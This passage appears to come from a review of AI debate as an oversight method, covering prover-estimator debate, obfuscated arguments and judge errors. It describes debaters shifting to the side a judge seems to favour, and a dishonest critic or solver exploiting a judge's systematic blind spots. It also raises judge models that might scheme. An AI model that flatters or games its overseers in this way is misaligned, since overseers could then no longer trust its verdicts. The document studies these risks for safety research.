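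The models then debated each other, arguing both sides of every question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured. Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own views could also explain the result. Haiku chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, regardless of which models were debating. Models learn from similar text, so a debater defending its own view was probably often defending Haiku's view too. Analysing only the questions where the debater and Haiku disagreed would help separate these explanations.

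However, GPT-5 rated arguments against a model's own position as clearer and more relevant than arguments for it. It compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, and the result held for all four debaters. Carro and colleagues note that people who lie often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this comparison carries over to AI. If judges reward elaborate arguments, debate training could favour models that argue against what they believe. But these ratings also came from a model, so they aren't independent evidence that the arguments were stronger.

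The models also adapted to the judge. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own and let the model choose a side. The models often chose the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely abandoned their own position when given no information about the judge.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even an honest debater facing a perfect judge can lose if it can't find the mistake in its opponent's argument. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

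*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90. So she divides the numbers from 2 to 89 into ten groups and claims that none of the groups contains a factor. Bob can easily find the factor 83 and show which claim is false.

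Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that it isn't prime, but neither has a practical way to find a factor. Bob knows that one of Alice's ten claims is false but not which one, so if he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of choosing the right group. Alice then divides that group into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. After three rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a thousand.

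The judge can't rely on a simple rule when Bob insists that Alice's long argument contains a mistake but can't locate it. Always siding with Alice would let her win with false arguments, while always siding with Bob would let him defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to say which is false. Alice then chooses one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

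In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, and the judge can check the claim. She gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so on average she gains nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can find. If she knew which group contained the factor, she could say that 90% was too high for the claim about that group and gain 0.9.

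Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover, using a limited amount of extra computation. Each additional part the prover uses at each stage multiplies the theoretical bound on the estimator's work by about eight.

An honest prover can win only if two further assumptions hold. Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim that could come up, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, and ρ should be small.

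For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them find this. Overturning the conclusion would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10, because if each step has a 10% chance of error, it could be certain that at least one step is wrong.

An honest prover is guaranteed an expected reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters break down a claim. With d = 3, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, while the final round alone can add or subtract as much as 1. Such a small advantage might be hard to detect during training. If the only arguments Alice can find for a true claim are unstable, she will lose on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety.

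The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers found and corrected the error. In practice, incentives may still go wrong. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under these rules on checkable questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Mistakes the judge always makes

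Prover-estimator debate still relies on the judge to get the final, simple claims right. Irving (2025) says in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a debate procedure must be safe even if the people it consults make random or systematic errors. Asking people the same question again can remove only the random errors.

As Carro and colleagues summarise it, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

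Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 simple steps and the judge always misjudges the same ten. The judge would assess a randomly chosen step correctly 99% of the time. But a dishonest critic that has learned the judge's weaknesses can win every time by challenging one of those ten steps.

If three judges had independent blind spots, a majority would misjudge a step with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. About three-quarters of such arguments would then contain no step on which the critic could fool the majority. If the judges had the same blind spots, the critic could still fool them on all ten steps.

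The panel experiments in the previous section suggest that model judges often make the same errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model panels was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

### What the debate safety case needs from its judge

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for an AI research agent uses prover-estimator debate, with models simulating human judges. These models must be competent at assessing the outcome of a debate. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they mainly worry about systematic ones. The judge models must also not be scheming, though the researchers are optimistic that the safeguards for the research agent would work for the judges too.

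Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where a few mistakes do little harm, so the judge needn't be perfect. But they worry that some false claims may have compelling step-by-step defences. They say some kinds of debate, such as those with cross-examination, avoid this problem, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

Current model judges don't meet the requirement about systematic errors. Even in mathematics, Kenton and colleagues' judge had weaknesses that the solver could learn to exploit, and the untrained Qwen model consistently overrated weak objections in LMCA. Training on expert ratings largely corrected this overrating, but the researchers tested the trained judge only on objections that nobody had optimised to get high ratings from it, so a debater trained against it might find new weaknesses.

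Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, but still expect reasoning errors. They consider getting good human judgments one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and suggest better tools and a better choice of judges.

Helping judges notice manipulation might improve their judgments. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, people who correctly identified which side's arguments the experimenters had rewritten chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% identified the rewritten side, and they may have been more careful readers to begin with.
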